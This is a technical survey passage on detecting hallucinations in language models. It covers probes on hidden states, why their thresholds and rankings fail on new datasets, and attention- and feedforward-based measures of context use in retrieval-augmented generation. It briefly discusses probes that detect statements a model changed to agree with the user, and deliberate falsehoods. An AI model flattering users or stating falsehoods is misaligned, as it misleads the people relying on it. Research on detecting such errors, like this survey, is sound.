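Even if a detector ranks new answers well, its old threshold may be useless. Suppose that every hidden state in a new dataset differs from those in the old one by the same vector d, perhaps because the prompts have a different format. The probe then computes

w·(h + d) + b = (w·h + b) + w·d.

If a new dataset shifts every hidden state by the same vector d, a linear detector with weights w shifts every answer's score before the sigmoid by w·d. The AUROC stays the same because the order of the answers doesn't change. But if w·d is 3, a correct answer's score rises from −2 to 1, and its predicted probability of being a hallucination rises from 0.12 to 0.73. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector now flags it. Differences between real datasets are less uniform and can also make the ranking worse, which a new threshold can't fix.

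Dubanowska and colleagues report a similar case, in which SAPLMA, trained on RAGTruth's question-answering task, flagged all 150 of the business descriptions. Its AUROC on them was 0.59, slightly above chance, so its scores contained a little information that was lost when the threshold was applied.

This affects how to read their other results because, as the previous section noted, they seem to have calculated many AUROCs from yes-or-no predictions. A detector that flags every answer then gets an AUROC of exactly 0.5, even if its underlying scores rank the answers well.

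One of their classifiers uses features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses a hidden state as a long list of mostly zero values. In five of the six transfers from one RAGTruth task to another, it flagged every answer, and its published AUROC is exactly 0.5. In the sixth, it flagged all but one of the 150 answers. That one was sound, so the true-positive rate (TPR) was 1 and the false-positive rate (FPR) was 97/98. The formula (1 + TPR − FPR)/2 then gives 0.5051, which matches the published AUROC.

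The logistic regression results show the same pattern, with AUROC matching recall to within rounding in most of the transfer tests. Their near-chance scores therefore show that the old thresholds failed on the new datasets, but the rankings might have been better than those scores suggest. SAPLMA's scores don't have this problem, so its score of 0.55 on SQuAD is stronger evidence that transfer from RAGTruth was poor, though it comes from one detector on one model.

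### When hallucinations become rarer

A threshold can also fail when the share of hallucinated answers changes, even if the detector's error rates do not. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hallucinations and falsely flags 20% of sound answers. If half of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, it flags 400 hallucinations and 100 sound answers, so its precision is 400/500, or 0.80. If only 10% are hallucinated, it flags 80 hallucinations and 180 sound answers. The AUROC is unchanged, but precision falls to 80/260, or 0.31, so most of the flagged answers are sound.

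F1 drops from 0.80 to 0.44 in this example. At RAGTruth's overall hallucination rate of 34.9%, it would be 0.74. The Grounding Probe's F1 falls from 0.76 on the whole test set to about 0.40 on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, which hallucinate in roughly 10% of their answers. That fall is only a little larger than the example's drop from 0.74 to 0.44, so the lower hallucination rate could explain most of it. The probe's somewhat weaker ranking on these two generators could explain the rest.

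If only the rate has changed, an operator can correct for it. Rathmayr and colleagues gave hallucinated and sound answers equal total weight in training, so the probe's output p treats the two as equally common. For a true rate r, the corrected odds of hallucination are

p/(1 − p) × r/(1 − r).

With r = 0.1, the second factor is 1/9, so an answer is more likely to be hallucinated than sound only if p is above 0.9, instead of 0.5. This assumes that p was an accurate probability, which is a less safe assumption on unfamiliar data. Even within RAGTruth, the average gap between the predicted and actual rates reached 0.12 on individual tasks, and Rathmayr and colleagues warn that the default threshold is further off on other datasets.

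Choosing the threshold using labelled answers from the new dataset is more reliable. Obeso and colleagues report the share of hallucinations caught at a 10% false-positive rate. For the smaller model's linear probe, this was 58% on HealthBench and 59% on its usual test set. Because this measure sets a new threshold for each dataset, the result shows that the probe ranked hallucinations about as well on HealthBench, but not that the old threshold would have worked there.

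An operator can do the same by scoring a sample of sound answers and setting the threshold at the score that only 10% of them exceed. With 200 randomly chosen sound answers, the real false-positive rate will usually be within about four percentage points of the target. Checking how many hallucinations this threshold catches takes more labeling when hallucinations are rare. If 10% of answers contain one, someone would have to label about 1,000 answers to find 100 hallucinations.

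## Why does a signal learned on one dataset fail on another?

Researchers disagree about why probes rank answers badly on new data. The direction that separates hallucinated from correct answers may differ between datasets, perhaps because the datasets contain different kinds of errors. Hidden states may reflect whether a model is recalling something familiar rather than whether its answer is correct. Or the probe may have learned a feature that happened to coincide with errors in its training data. Testing how well a new probe works when trained on the new dataset can help distinguish between these explanations.

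### Directions that differ between datasets

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, studied paired examples from TruthfulQA, HaluEval's dialogues and FaithDial, a dataset of information-seeking conversations. They averaged the hidden states of the hallucinated answers (μ1) and of the sound ones (μ0), and took the difference:

δ = μ1 − μ0.

The simplest detector scores an answer by how far the answer's hidden state lies along δ. The table compares this detector's results with those of others, averaged over the three datasets and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

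| What the classifier uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Whole hidden state, with a penalty on large weights | 0.952 |
| Whole hidden state, no penalty | 0.928 |
| δ and four other directions | 0.891 |
| δ alone | 0.834 |
| Everything except δ | 0.499 |

Removing δ would have the effect shown in the last row on almost any dataset, so the result is not proof that δ carries the entire signal. Without δ, hallucinated and sound answers have the same average h, so any linear score w·h also has the same average for both. The AUROC will then be close to 0.5 unless the two sets of scores have very different shapes.

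Suppose each hidden state has just two numbers, (n, n) for a sound answer and (n + 1, n) for a hallucinated one, where n varies randomly from answer to answer. Subtracting the second number from the first gives 0 for every sound answer and 1 for every hallucinated one, which makes a perfect detector. Here δ is (1, 0), so a detector that uses δ alone uses only the first number, and the variation in n blurs the difference between sound and hallucinated answers. Removing δ leaves only the second number, which is useless by itself, but the perfect detector needs it to cancel the variation in n. The gap between 0.834 and 0.952 shows that directions other than δ matter in the real data too.

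The directions from different datasets are, on average, nearly at right angles to each other. Their cosine averages only about 0.12, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means a right angle.

| | Sound answers | Hallucinated answers | δ | AUROC using A's δ | AUROC using B's δ | AUROC using the sum of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | (0, 1), (0, −1) | (2, 1), (2, −1) | (2, 0) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
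| Dataset B | (1, 0), (−1, 0) | (1, 2), (−1, 2) | (0, 2) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.875 |

The δ learned on dataset A gives both hallucinated answers in A a score of 4 and both sound answers a score of 0. On dataset B, it gives the hallucinated answers scores of 2 and −2, and the sound answers the same two scores. Of the four pairs of a hallucinated and a sound answer, it ranks one correctly, ranks one backwards and ties two, so the AUROC is 0.5. A cosine of 0.12 between two datasets' δ vectors is only slightly better. If scores followed a bell curve and hidden states varied equally in every direction, an AUROC of 0.834 on the first dataset would fall to about 0.55 on the second.

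Lee and colleagues think the directions differ because the datasets contain different types of hallucination. As evidence, they report a cosine of 0.849 between the directions from two halves of TruthfulQA, split by question category. But the halves share a format and the same writers, so quirks of the dataset would also produce a high cosine.

A small pilot with Qwen2.5 7B Instruct is harder to reconcile with the paper's explanation. Detection reached an AUROC of 0.943 on TruthfulQA's prepared answers, but δ from those answers scored only 0.477 on answers the model generated itself. The cosine between the δ directions from the two sets was −0.095. Both sets answered TruthfulQA questions, so the main change was who wrote the answers. The comparison somewhat overstates the fall, because 0.943 appears to be the full probe's score. With δ alone, the base version of this model scored 0.815 on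 the prepared answers. Even so, a drop to chance suggests that δ partly reflects how the benchmark's true and false answers were worded.

Their best evidence against such an artefact is an experiment that added multiples of δ to the model's hidden states. This changed its multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA by up to 0.058, while ten random directions had no consistent effect. But by their definition, adding δ moves a hidden state towards the hallucinated average, yet they describe it as moving away, and accuracy went up. Until someone resolves this contradiction in sign, the experiment is weak evidence that δ is a hallucination signal.

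### Can labels or combined directions repair the geometry?

If only the direction has changed, a few labelled answers from the new dataset should be enough to find the new one. Lee and colleagues tested this with Mistral 7B, using 500 labelled examples from the target dataset to adapt a probe trained on another. AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.75 and averaged 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes trained fully on the target. The adapted probes therefore achieved less than half of the fully trained probes' gain over chance, though Lee and colleagues call this a rapid recovery. An operator would also want to know whether a new probe trained on those 500 examples alone does as well.

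They also propose a detector that combines the δ directions of several reference datasets, so that it needs no new labels. They did not test it, but Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, had already tried something close. They trained probes on seven datasets covering general knowledge, biology and mathematics. For each target dataset, they then allowed only weighted sums of the other six probes:

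θ = α₁θ₁ + … + α₆θ₆.

Even with the six α values fitted to the target task, the combined probe did worse than a probe trained directly on the target. A single probe trained on pooled answers from the other six datasets also lost substantial accuracy. In the made-up example, the same would happen with a third dataset whose errors lay along a third axis, because no mixture of the first two directions could detect them.

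Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that poor transfer between pairs of datasets doesn't rule out a direction that works on all of them. The last column of the example illustrates this, since the sum of the two directions scores 0.875 on both datasets although neither direction alone transfers to the other dataset.

One set of experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and five types of true and false statements: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes transferred well among these types but scored only about 0.55 on answers that the model had changed to agree with the user. A probe trained on all domains did well on each of them. This is good evidence that a shared direction exists, although much of the data concerns deliberate falsehoods rather than ordinary hallucinations.

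The result is consistent with Azizian and colleagues' findings, because the successful probe was trained on examples from every domain it was tested on. A shared direction may exist but be impossible to find without labels from the new domain. Training on many datasets might remove the need for those labels. Ying and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly across tasks, while probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy.

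They also show that the ordinary cosine is a crude guide to transfer. Hidden states vary a lot along a few directions and hardly at all along most others, so two probes can have very different weights and still give similar scores. Their alternative weights the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B).

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is partly expected, because a probe whose scores closely track those of a near-perfect probe must also rank the answers well. An operator can't use the measure to predict poor transfer in advance, since fitting w_B requires labelled answers from the new dataset.

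### Different skills and different pathways

Orgad and colleagues suggest that the directions differ between datasets because models encode truthfulness separately for each skill. In their tests on ten datasets, probes transferred best between tasks that need similar skills. TriviaQA, HotpotQA and a set of questions about film roles, which all require factual recall, formed one group. Three datasets that test common-sense reasoning formed another. The pattern had exceptions, including an asymmetry in transfer between trivia and mathematics that they couldn't explain.

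Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) report in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks and in later layers for reasoning tasks. A probe that works at one layer for one task may therefore be at the wrong layer for another, and testing transfer at a single layer may underestimate what the two tasks share. Instructing the model to judge whether a statement is correct also changed the directions.

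Azizian and colleagues' results suggest that training a separate detector for each skill helps little by itself. Their task-specific probes did only slightly better than a single probe trained on all seven datasets, including the target. Most of the benefit seems to come from having labels for the target task.

Errors can also differ within one dataset. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, studied 12 models on four question-answering datasets. They stopped all later tokens from attending to the key words in each question, such as "capital" and "South Carolina". They called an answer question-anchored if this reversed the probe's prediction and answer-anchored if it did not.

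This test defines the two groups, so it can't also prove that they are distinct. Two other interventions give better evidence. Replacing the question's subject with one from another question flipped the probe's prediction much more often for question-anchored answers than for answer-anchored ones. Deleting the question barely changed the probe's output for answer-anchored answers. So the probe relies on the link between question and answer in some cases and on the answer alone in others.

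Question-anchored answers were more often correct and tended to concern more popular subjects. Moving from famous people to obscure ones could therefore change which signal a probe needs. Luo and colleagues built a detector with one probe for each pathway and a classifier that weights them. On Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, it beat an ordinary probe by 1.8 to 4.4 AUROC points. Adjusting the attention between question and answer gave larger gains of 2.6 to 8.9 points. These gains are useful within familiar datasets, but they don't show that separate probes would transfer better.

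### Recall instead of truth

A more pessimistic explanation is that the probes never detected truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned about the subject. For example, a model that wrongly says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is using a strong association from its training data, much as it would for a correct answer, whereas a model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston may guess that she was born in Portland.

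To separate the two kinds of error, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They classed an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. They then trained a separate detector to tell each kind of error from correct answers.

| Signal | Llama 3 8B, associated | Llama 3 8B, unassociated | Mistral 7B, associated | Mistral 7B, unassociated |
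|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Subject's hidden state | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |

Part of this contrast comes from the sorting rule, which classifies errors as unassociated when they depend least on the subject and so differ most from typical correct answers. Even so, detectors trained specifically on associated errors scored only 0.69 at best. Cheang and colleagues recommend checking answers against external sources as well.

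Can this explain poor transfer? Associated errors make up only about 1% of Llama's errors on the least popular subjects, but 29% on the most popular ones. If one probe had the two AUROCs in the table's first row, its overall score on a set of answers with a share s of associated errors would be

0.69s + 0.93(1 − s).

Moving from the least to the most popular subjects would lower the score from about 0.93 to 0.86. This loss is noticeable but much smaller than in many transfer tests, where the score falls to around 0.5. If the recall explanation is right, a newly trained probe should also struggle on the same answers. The explanation therefore fits datasets that are hard for every probe better than cases where retraining restores the score.

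Results from Orgad and colleagues support part of this account. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and trained probes to recognise different patterns of error. The probes identified questions that drew many different answers with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90, but reached only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the model mostly repeated the same wrong answer.

A probe can still detect errors that a model makes with high certainty. Simhi and colleagues looked at errors on questions that the model could answer correctly under another prompt. The model was highly certain in 9% to 43% of these errors, depending on the model, dataset and measure of certainty. Detection methods based on certainty did much worse on these high-certainty errors than on hallucinations in general, while a linear probe did only slightly worse. Training the probe with extra high-certainty errors improved its results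 on them, though the improvement was again not tested on new datasets.

The two findings may be compatible because they involve different kinds of errors. In the experiments by Simhi and colleagues, the model had learned the right answer, so its hidden states could reflect a conflict between that answer and the one it gave. A model that has learned to associate Obama only with Chicago has no such conflict. Sorting the same set of answers by both methods would test this.

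### Features that only accompany truth

A probe can also succeed by learning something that coincides with truth in its training data. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested this in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They rebuilt SAPLMA for LLaMA 30B, trained it on ordinary statements such as "The earth orbits the sun", and tested it on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", about half of which were true.

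The probe's accuracy was 81% to 83% on ordinary scientific statements, depending on the layer, but 37% to 41% on negated ones, which is worse than guessing. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18% on the negated statements, because nearly all its correct answers would have become wrong. So the probe responded somewhat to negation, but not enough to judge most negated statements correctly.

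The obvious remedy is to include negated statements in training, but Levinstein and Herrmann's test of it was weak. They added 550 negated statements about companies, which made up only about 3% of the training data, so a probe could still fit most of its examples by using the old feature. Accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose only to between 53% and 60%, and they concluded that the probes were probably not finding a representation of truth.

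Ying and colleagues cite a later, less pessimistic account, a 2024 paper by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler that explains the failure with two directions instead of one. Suppose the hidden states are (1, 2) for a true ordinary statement, (−1, −2) for a false one, (1, −2) for a true negated statement and (−1, 2) for a false negated one. A probe trained only on ordinary statements might use the weights (1, 2), which give true statements a score of 5 and false ones −5. On negated statements, the same weights give true ones −3 and false ones 3, so the probe misclassifies them all. Yet the first number alone separates true from false in all four cases, and a probe trained with enough negated examples could learn to rely on it.

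Levinstein and Herrmann report that CCS also fails to generalise in basic ways. CCS requires the probabilities it assigns to a claim and its negation to add up to one. Truth meets this requirement, but so does any other feature that reverses when the claim is negated, such as whether most people believe it. Labelled examples of unpopular truths and popular falsehoods could separate truth from common belief, but CCS trains without labels.

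## What do signals of context use measure in retrieval-augmented generation?

Several detectors for retrieval-augmented generation try to measure how much the model used the supplied documents and how much it used its parametric knowledge (what it learned in training). They are based on a theory of why errors occur, whereas a probe learns from labelled answers which features of the hidden states accompany errors, and can learn the wrong ones. The theory is that when an answer should rest on the documents, a word that depends little on them and heavily on parametric knowledge is more likely to be unsupported.

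The theory covers faithfulness errors and assumes that the documents contain what the model needs. In the Eiffel Tower example, if the passage gives 1899 but the model writes "1889", the model has presumably relied on parametric knowledge. "The tower stands in Paris" is harder to judge, because the passage supports it but most models would write it without the passage. A detector that flags low context use may therefore raise a false alarm.

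### Attention to the context

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, measured context use with attention weights alone. Suppose an attention head gives the N context tokens the weights a_1, …, a_N and the t − 1 answer tokens written so far the weights b_1, …, b_(t−1). Then

C = (1/N) Σ a_i, G = (1/(t−1)) Σ b_j, lookback ratio = C / (C + G).

C and G are averages per token, so the ratio is not the share of attention that goes to the context. For example, if a head puts 80% of its attention on a 1,000-token context and 20% on the 50 answer tokens so far, C is 0.0008, G is 0.004, and the ratio is 0.17. If the head keeps the same 80/20 split until the answer has 200 tokens, G falls to 0.001 and the ratio rises to 0.44.

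The ratio therefore depends partly on the lengths of the context and the answer. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) report a mean context length of 1,300 characters for RAGTruth's question-answering task and 9,300 for their own benchmark, TRIVIA+. With a context seven times as long and the same 80/20 split, the first ratio would drop from 0.17 to 0.03.

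Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, so each answer token has 1,024 ratios. Chuang and colleagues averaged each head's ratio over a stretch of text and trained a logistic regression on the averages. *LEMON* (2026), a paper on monitoring new models, still describes these features and sets G to zero for the first answer token, which has no earlier answer tokens to attend to.

To create the training data, Llama 2 7B summarised 1,000 news articles and answered 2,655 questions from supplied documents, and GPT-4o marked the hallucinated spans in its output. The table compares the lookback ratios with hidden states from layer 28. In each cell, the first AUROC is for a detector trained on the answers and the second is for one trained on the summaries.

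| Test | Lookback ratios | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Marked spans, same task | 0.91, 0.89 | 0.91, 0.83 |
| Marked spans, other task | 0.85, 0.82 | 0.84, 0.85 |
| Eight-token windows, same task | 0.87, 0.85 | 0.97, 0.95 |
| Eight-token windows, other task | 0.66, 0.66 | 0.58, 0.59 |

The windows are the more realistic test, because a deployed detector doesn't know in advance where a hallucination begins and ends. In this test, lookback ratios transfer better than hidden states, but only reach 0.66. They do clearly worse than hidden states on the task used for training. With marked spans, neither signal consistently transfers better.

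More attention to the context also points to fewer hallucinations only for some heads. The classifier treated a high ratio as evidence of sound text on some heads (positive weights) and of hallucination on others (negative weights). When trained on questions and tested on summaries, it scored 0.75 with only the 100 most positive heads, 0.74 with only the 100 most negative, and 0.83 with the 100 heads that had the largest weights of either sign. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the negative heads help keep an answer consistent with itself and so need to attend to what the model has already written.

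A high lookback ratio means an attention head assigned more weight per token to the context than to the answer generated so far. It doesn't show which passage received the weight, or what the model did with the information.

### ReDeEP's two scores

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, tried to measure the use of context and of parametric knowledge separately. Their external context score starts with the 10% of context tokens to which a head attends most. It averages those tokens' final-layer hidden states into a vector e and compares this with the final-layer hidden state x of the current answer token:

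E = (e · x) / (‖e‖ ‖x‖).

A high score means the answer token's hidden state resembles those of the context tokens the head attended to. ReDeEP uses this score only for a few "copying heads", whose weights tend to make the tokens they attend to more likely to be output.

The parametric knowledge score measures how much each feedforward network changes the model's prediction, because earlier research found much of a model's knowledge in these networks. To get a prediction from the middle of the model, Sun and colleagues use the logit lens, which converts an intermediate hidden state into token probabilities as if it came from the last layer. The score P is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the probabilities before and after the feedforward network. The ICR score uses the same divergence.

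Suppose only two years are possible, each a single token. The feedforward network lowers the probability of 1899, the year in the passage, from 0.8 to 0.3 and raises that of 1889 from 0.2 to 0.7. With base-2 logarithms, P is 0.19. P would also be 0.19 if the network had made the reverse change, towards the year in the passage. A high score therefore means that the feedforward network changed the prediction a lot, whether or not the change favoured the document.

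The combined score for a token is

H = α Σ P − β Σ E,

summed over chosen layers for P and chosen heads for E. Averaging H over the answer's tokens gives the answer's score. The method needs attention weights as well as the hidden states before and after the feedforward networks.

Sun and colleagues also built a version that works on chunks of text. It uses attention to match each chunk of the answer with a chunk of the documents, then compares the two with a separate embedding model, which turns text into a vector that reflects its meaning. This raised AUROC over the token version by 0.07 to 0.12 on Dolly, but changed it by only −0.02 to +0.01 on RAGTruth. The gain on Dolly is a reason for caution about the theory, because the similarity score in this version comes from the text, and attention only determines which chunks are compared.

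### How well the evidence supports ReDeEP's account

In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had a higher average context score on answers without hallucinations than on hallucinated ones. Feedforward networks in the later layers had higher parametric scores on hallucinated answers. These comparisons used RAGTruth's training set, which mixes three tasks with very different hallucination rates. Differences between tasks could therefore explain part of the pattern, as they do for ReDeEP's overall AUROC.

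To test for a causal link, Sun and colleagues replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise and, separately, multiplied the output of five late feedforward networks by ten. Both changes lowered the probability the model assigned to sound answers, and did so more than the same changes to nearby heads and layers. So these components matter for producing sound answers, but the experiment doesn't show that ordinary hallucinations arise from failures in them. Disrupting an important component will make correct text less likely whatever causes hallucinations.

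In a second, more relevant intervention, Sun and colleagues strengthened the copying heads and weakened the late feedforward networks whenever a token's score passed a threshold during generation. GPT-4o compared the resulting answers with the originals and more often judged the new ones more truthful.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether attention had missed the relevant passage when Llama 2 7B hallucinated. Attention had reached the passage in 77.5% of cases, according to GPT-4o. They conclude that the model usually lost the information after attending to it. This is a problem for any detector that treats attention to the right passage as proof that the model used it.

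Another result fits the theory less well than they suggest. They selected sound answers to questions that the model could also answer without documents, and found lower parametric scores for these than for hallucinated answers. One might expect a model that has learned the answer to draw more on its parametric knowledge. Perhaps the score partly measures how much trouble the model has choosing a word.

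The two scores also vary in usefulness. With the token version on RAGTruth, the context score alone reached 0.72 to 0.80 on the three Llama models, and adding the parametric score raised this by only 0.01 to 0.02. On Dolly, with the chunk version and Llama 3 8B, the context score alone reached 0.617. The parametric score alone reached 0.733, and adding the context score raised this only to 0.735.

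The best settings used 1 to 11 heads and 1 to 30 layers, and operators have to retune them for new data. For Llama 3 8B on RAGTruth, the token version added up parametric scores from 30 of the model's 32 layers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few late layers are responsible.

Another objection is that a token's probability has more than two sources. *TPA* (2025) divides it into seven parts: the question, the retrieved documents, the answer so far, the current token, the feedforward networks, the final normalisation step and the initial embedding. Unlike ReDeEP's two scores, these parts add up to the token's probability, so a detector can compare their sizes directly.

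### Swapping the documents

Yeh, Li and Mallick measure context use more directly in *LUMINA* (2025). They run the model twice over the same answer, once with the retrieved documents and once with random documents from another item, and compare its predictions for each token. If the documents matter, the predictions should differ.

They measure the difference with maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between probability distributions that takes account of which tokens have similar embeddings. With the cosine-based similarity they chose, the formula simplifies to

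E = ½ ‖m_retrieved − m_random‖², where m = Σ p(v) u_v.

Here p(v) is the probability of token v and u_v is its embedding, scaled to length 1. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to 1899 and 0.1 to 1889 with the retrieved passage, and the reverse with a random passage. If the cosine between the two tokens' embeddings is 0.6, then E = ½ × 0.8² × (2 − 2 × 0.6) = 0.26. If the probabilities are the same with both passages, E is 0.

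A high score means the documents changed the model's prediction. This is better evidence of use than attention because it measures an effect, but the changed prediction may still disagree with the documents. A low score is more ambiguous. After "The tower stands in", the model will probably predict "Paris" with either passage, so E will be low even though the retrieved passage supports the answer. E can also be low because the model receives the same earlier answer tokens both times, and once it has written most of a name, those tokens may be enough to predict the rest.

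To measure the use of parametric knowledge, Yeh and colleagues look at how late the model settles on its most probable token. Let p be that token's final probability, p_l its logit-lens probability at layer l, and H_l the entropy of all the logit-lens probabilities at that layer. Then

R = Σ l · (1 − min(p_l/p, 1)) / Σ (l/H_l),

with both sums running over every layer except the last. Consider a four-layer model in which each H_l is 1 and the final probability is 0.8. If the token's probability at the first three layers is 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, R is 1.875/6 = 0.31. If it is 0, 0 and 0.4, R is 4.5/6 = 0.75. When the model samples a token other than the most probable one, Yeh and colleagues reduce R in proportion to how much less probable that token was.

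A high R shows only that the model settled on its prediction in the later layers. This is weak evidence that the prediction came from parametric knowledge, because attention also operates in those layers and could be bringing in information from the documents.

The final score is ½R − ½E, averaged over the answer's tokens. E depends only on the output probabilities and R includes every layer but the last, so there is no need to choose particular heads or layers, which removes most of the tuning that ReDeEP requires. The weight of ½ is still a choice, and a different weight was best for two of the four models, but using ½ lowered their area under the precision-recall curve by less than 0.025.

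Yeh and colleagues point out that earlier work tested whether such scores correlate with hallucination but not whether they measure context use. They therefore tested four predictions, including that E should be higher and R lower when the model has documents than when it has none. All four predictions held on all four models. But the tests used more than 65,000 tokens, so even a small average difference would be statistically significant, and they provide little evidence that the scores are accurate for a single answer.

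### LUMINA's results

The table gives AUROC for LUMINA and for Yeh and colleagues' own runs of ReDeEP. It also includes Dubanowska and colleagues' RAGTruth rule, which flags every data-to-text answer. They published two figures for this rule on Llama 3 8B, and the table gives the one that matches their hallucination rates. HalluRAG is a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia articles, and none of its answers come from Llama 3 8B.

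| Generator | RAGTruth: LUMINA | RAGTruth: ReDeEP | RAGTruth: rule | HalluRAG: LUMINA | HalluRAG: ReDeEP | HalluRAG: best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.765 | 0.727 | 0.712 | 0.915 | 0.677 | 0.910 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.857 | 0.806 | 0.809 | 0.917 | 0.765 | 0.786 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.745 | 0.750 | 0.728 | – | – | – |
| Mistral 7B | 0.769 | 0.762 | 0.727 | 0.990 | 0.787 | 0.919 |

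On RAGTruth, LUMINA beats ReDeEP on three models and narrowly loses on Llama 3 8B. Its lead over the rule is about 0.02 on Llama 3 8B and 0.04 to 0.05 on the other models. In line with two of their four predictions, Yeh and colleagues found more context use in summaries than in question answering, and more use of parametric knowledge in data-to-text than in summaries. The scores therefore differ between tasks, and data-to-text is also the task with the most hallucinations. LUMINA may gain much of its RAGTruth score from these differences between tasks, which is why the comparison with the rule matters. Separate results for each task would show how much, and Yeh and colleagues recommend evaluating tasks separately.

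The HalluRAG results don't have this problem, because the dataset has a single task. LUMINA leads ReDeEP there by 0.15 to 0.24. Its lead over the best other method is smaller, and on Llama 2 7B a score based on the entropy of sampled answers comes within 0.01. These figures are also imprecise, because the published precision and recall values are consistent with only 79 test answers for each of the three generators, of which 20, 12 and 10 contain a hallucination.

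An analysis of LUMINA's errors on RAGTruth found that averaging scores across tokens can hide a short hallucination. GPT-5 sorted 50 missed hallucinations by cause and attributed 64% of them to summaries with generally low scores. In cases that Yeh and colleagues inspected themselves, the model had contradicted the source in one place but kept to it elsewhere. If 95 of a summary's 100 tokens score −0.2 and the other five, which are unsupported, score 0.8, the average is −0.15, close to the −0.2 of a summary with no errors.

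False alarms had other causes, and GPT-5 attributed 32% of them to wrong labels and 24% to poor documents. When the documents are vague or irrelevant, a model may correctly reply that it can't answer, which tends to produce a low E and a high R. Yet removing up to 30% of the sentences from the retrieved documents and adding relevant sentences to the random documents had little effect on three of the four models. On the fourth, Llama 2 13B, the area under the precision-recall curve fell by more than 0.1.

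### False citations and the role of parametric knowledge

In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) challenge the idea that heavy use of parametric knowledge is a warning sign. They study citations in long reports, where a true claim can have a false citation. In their example, a model correctly gives a dose of 100 mg but cites a document that lists 10 mg.

FACTUM calculates four scores at the token for the citation number. One concerns the attention sink, the first token of the input. Many attention heads attend strongly to it regardless of its meaning, and Dassen and colleagues suggest that this helps the model combine information from a long context. The last two columns show how the scores of correct citations compared with those of false ones.

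| Score | Calculation | A high score means | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual alignment | Cosine between the citation token's final hidden state and the attention-weighted average of the documents' | The citation token resembles the text that the head attended to | Higher | Depends on the classifier |
| Attention-sink use | Attention weight on the first token | The head put much of its attention on the sink | Higher | Higher |
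| Parametric force | Length of the vector that the feedforward network adds | The feedforward network changed the hidden state a lot | Higher | Higher |
| Pathway alignment | Cosine between the vectors that attention and the feedforward network add | The two changes point the same way | Higher | Depends on the classifier |

Dassen and colleagues found that strong activity in the feedforward networks accompanied correct citations, whereas ReDeEP's account implies that it should accompany errors. They conclude that a model's parametric knowledge can confirm what the documents contain, and that the model may fail because it does not coordinate that knowledge with the documents.

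This limits ReDeEP's theory but doesn't refute it. ReDeEP scores the words of a claim, while FACTUM scores a digit that points to a document, and a model can't learn in training which number a document will have in a prompt. FACTUM also measures feedforward activity differently, by the size of the change to the hidden state, because Dassen and colleagues consider the logit lens unreliable. But a large change doesn't necessarily alter the predicted word much. Dassen and colleagues also criticise ReDeEP's context score for covering the whole prompt, including the instructions and the attention sink, but Sun and colleagues' published formula uses only the retrieved context.

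One claim is that the relationship between pathway alignment and citation correctness reverses with model size. In the smaller model, correct citations had higher alignment. In the larger model, they had lower alignment under logistic regression, which had the best AUROC, but higher alignment under the other two classifiers. The larger model's results also came from only the 25% of heads and layers most correlated with the labels, while the smaller model's came from all of them. Because the experiment compared only two models and analyzed them differently, it can't establish that size caused the reversal.

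FACTUM with logistic regression detected false citations with an AUROC of 0.715 on the smaller model and 0.737 on the larger one, compared with 0.668 and 0.536 for ReDeEP's two scores. Perplexity, which needs no training, scored 0.638 and 0.670. The test is hard, with up to 15 documents per report. The data contain only 93 false citations from the smaller model and 107 from the larger. On the larger model, only a third of the citations that FACTUM flagged were false. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters provided the labels, and its agreement with human assessors was substantial (a kappa of 0.68, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance).

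### Measuring use with a different model

Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *InterpDetect*, calculated ReDeEP's two chunk-level scores with the very small model Qwen3 0.6B. They used the scores to judge Qwen's own answers and those of GPT-4.1 mini to questions about companies' financial reports. Each attention head gave a context score and each layer gave a parametric score, which made 476 scores for each sentence of an answer. They removed near-duplicates and trained a support vector classifier on the remaining 341. They flagged an answer if the classifier flagged any of its sentences.

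Hallucinated text in this model had lower context scores and higher late-layer parametric scores, which matches ReDeEP's general pattern. This result supports the pattern better than the RAGTruth results do, because it comes from data with only one task. But the link with copying heads did not hold, so Tan and colleagues used all the heads.

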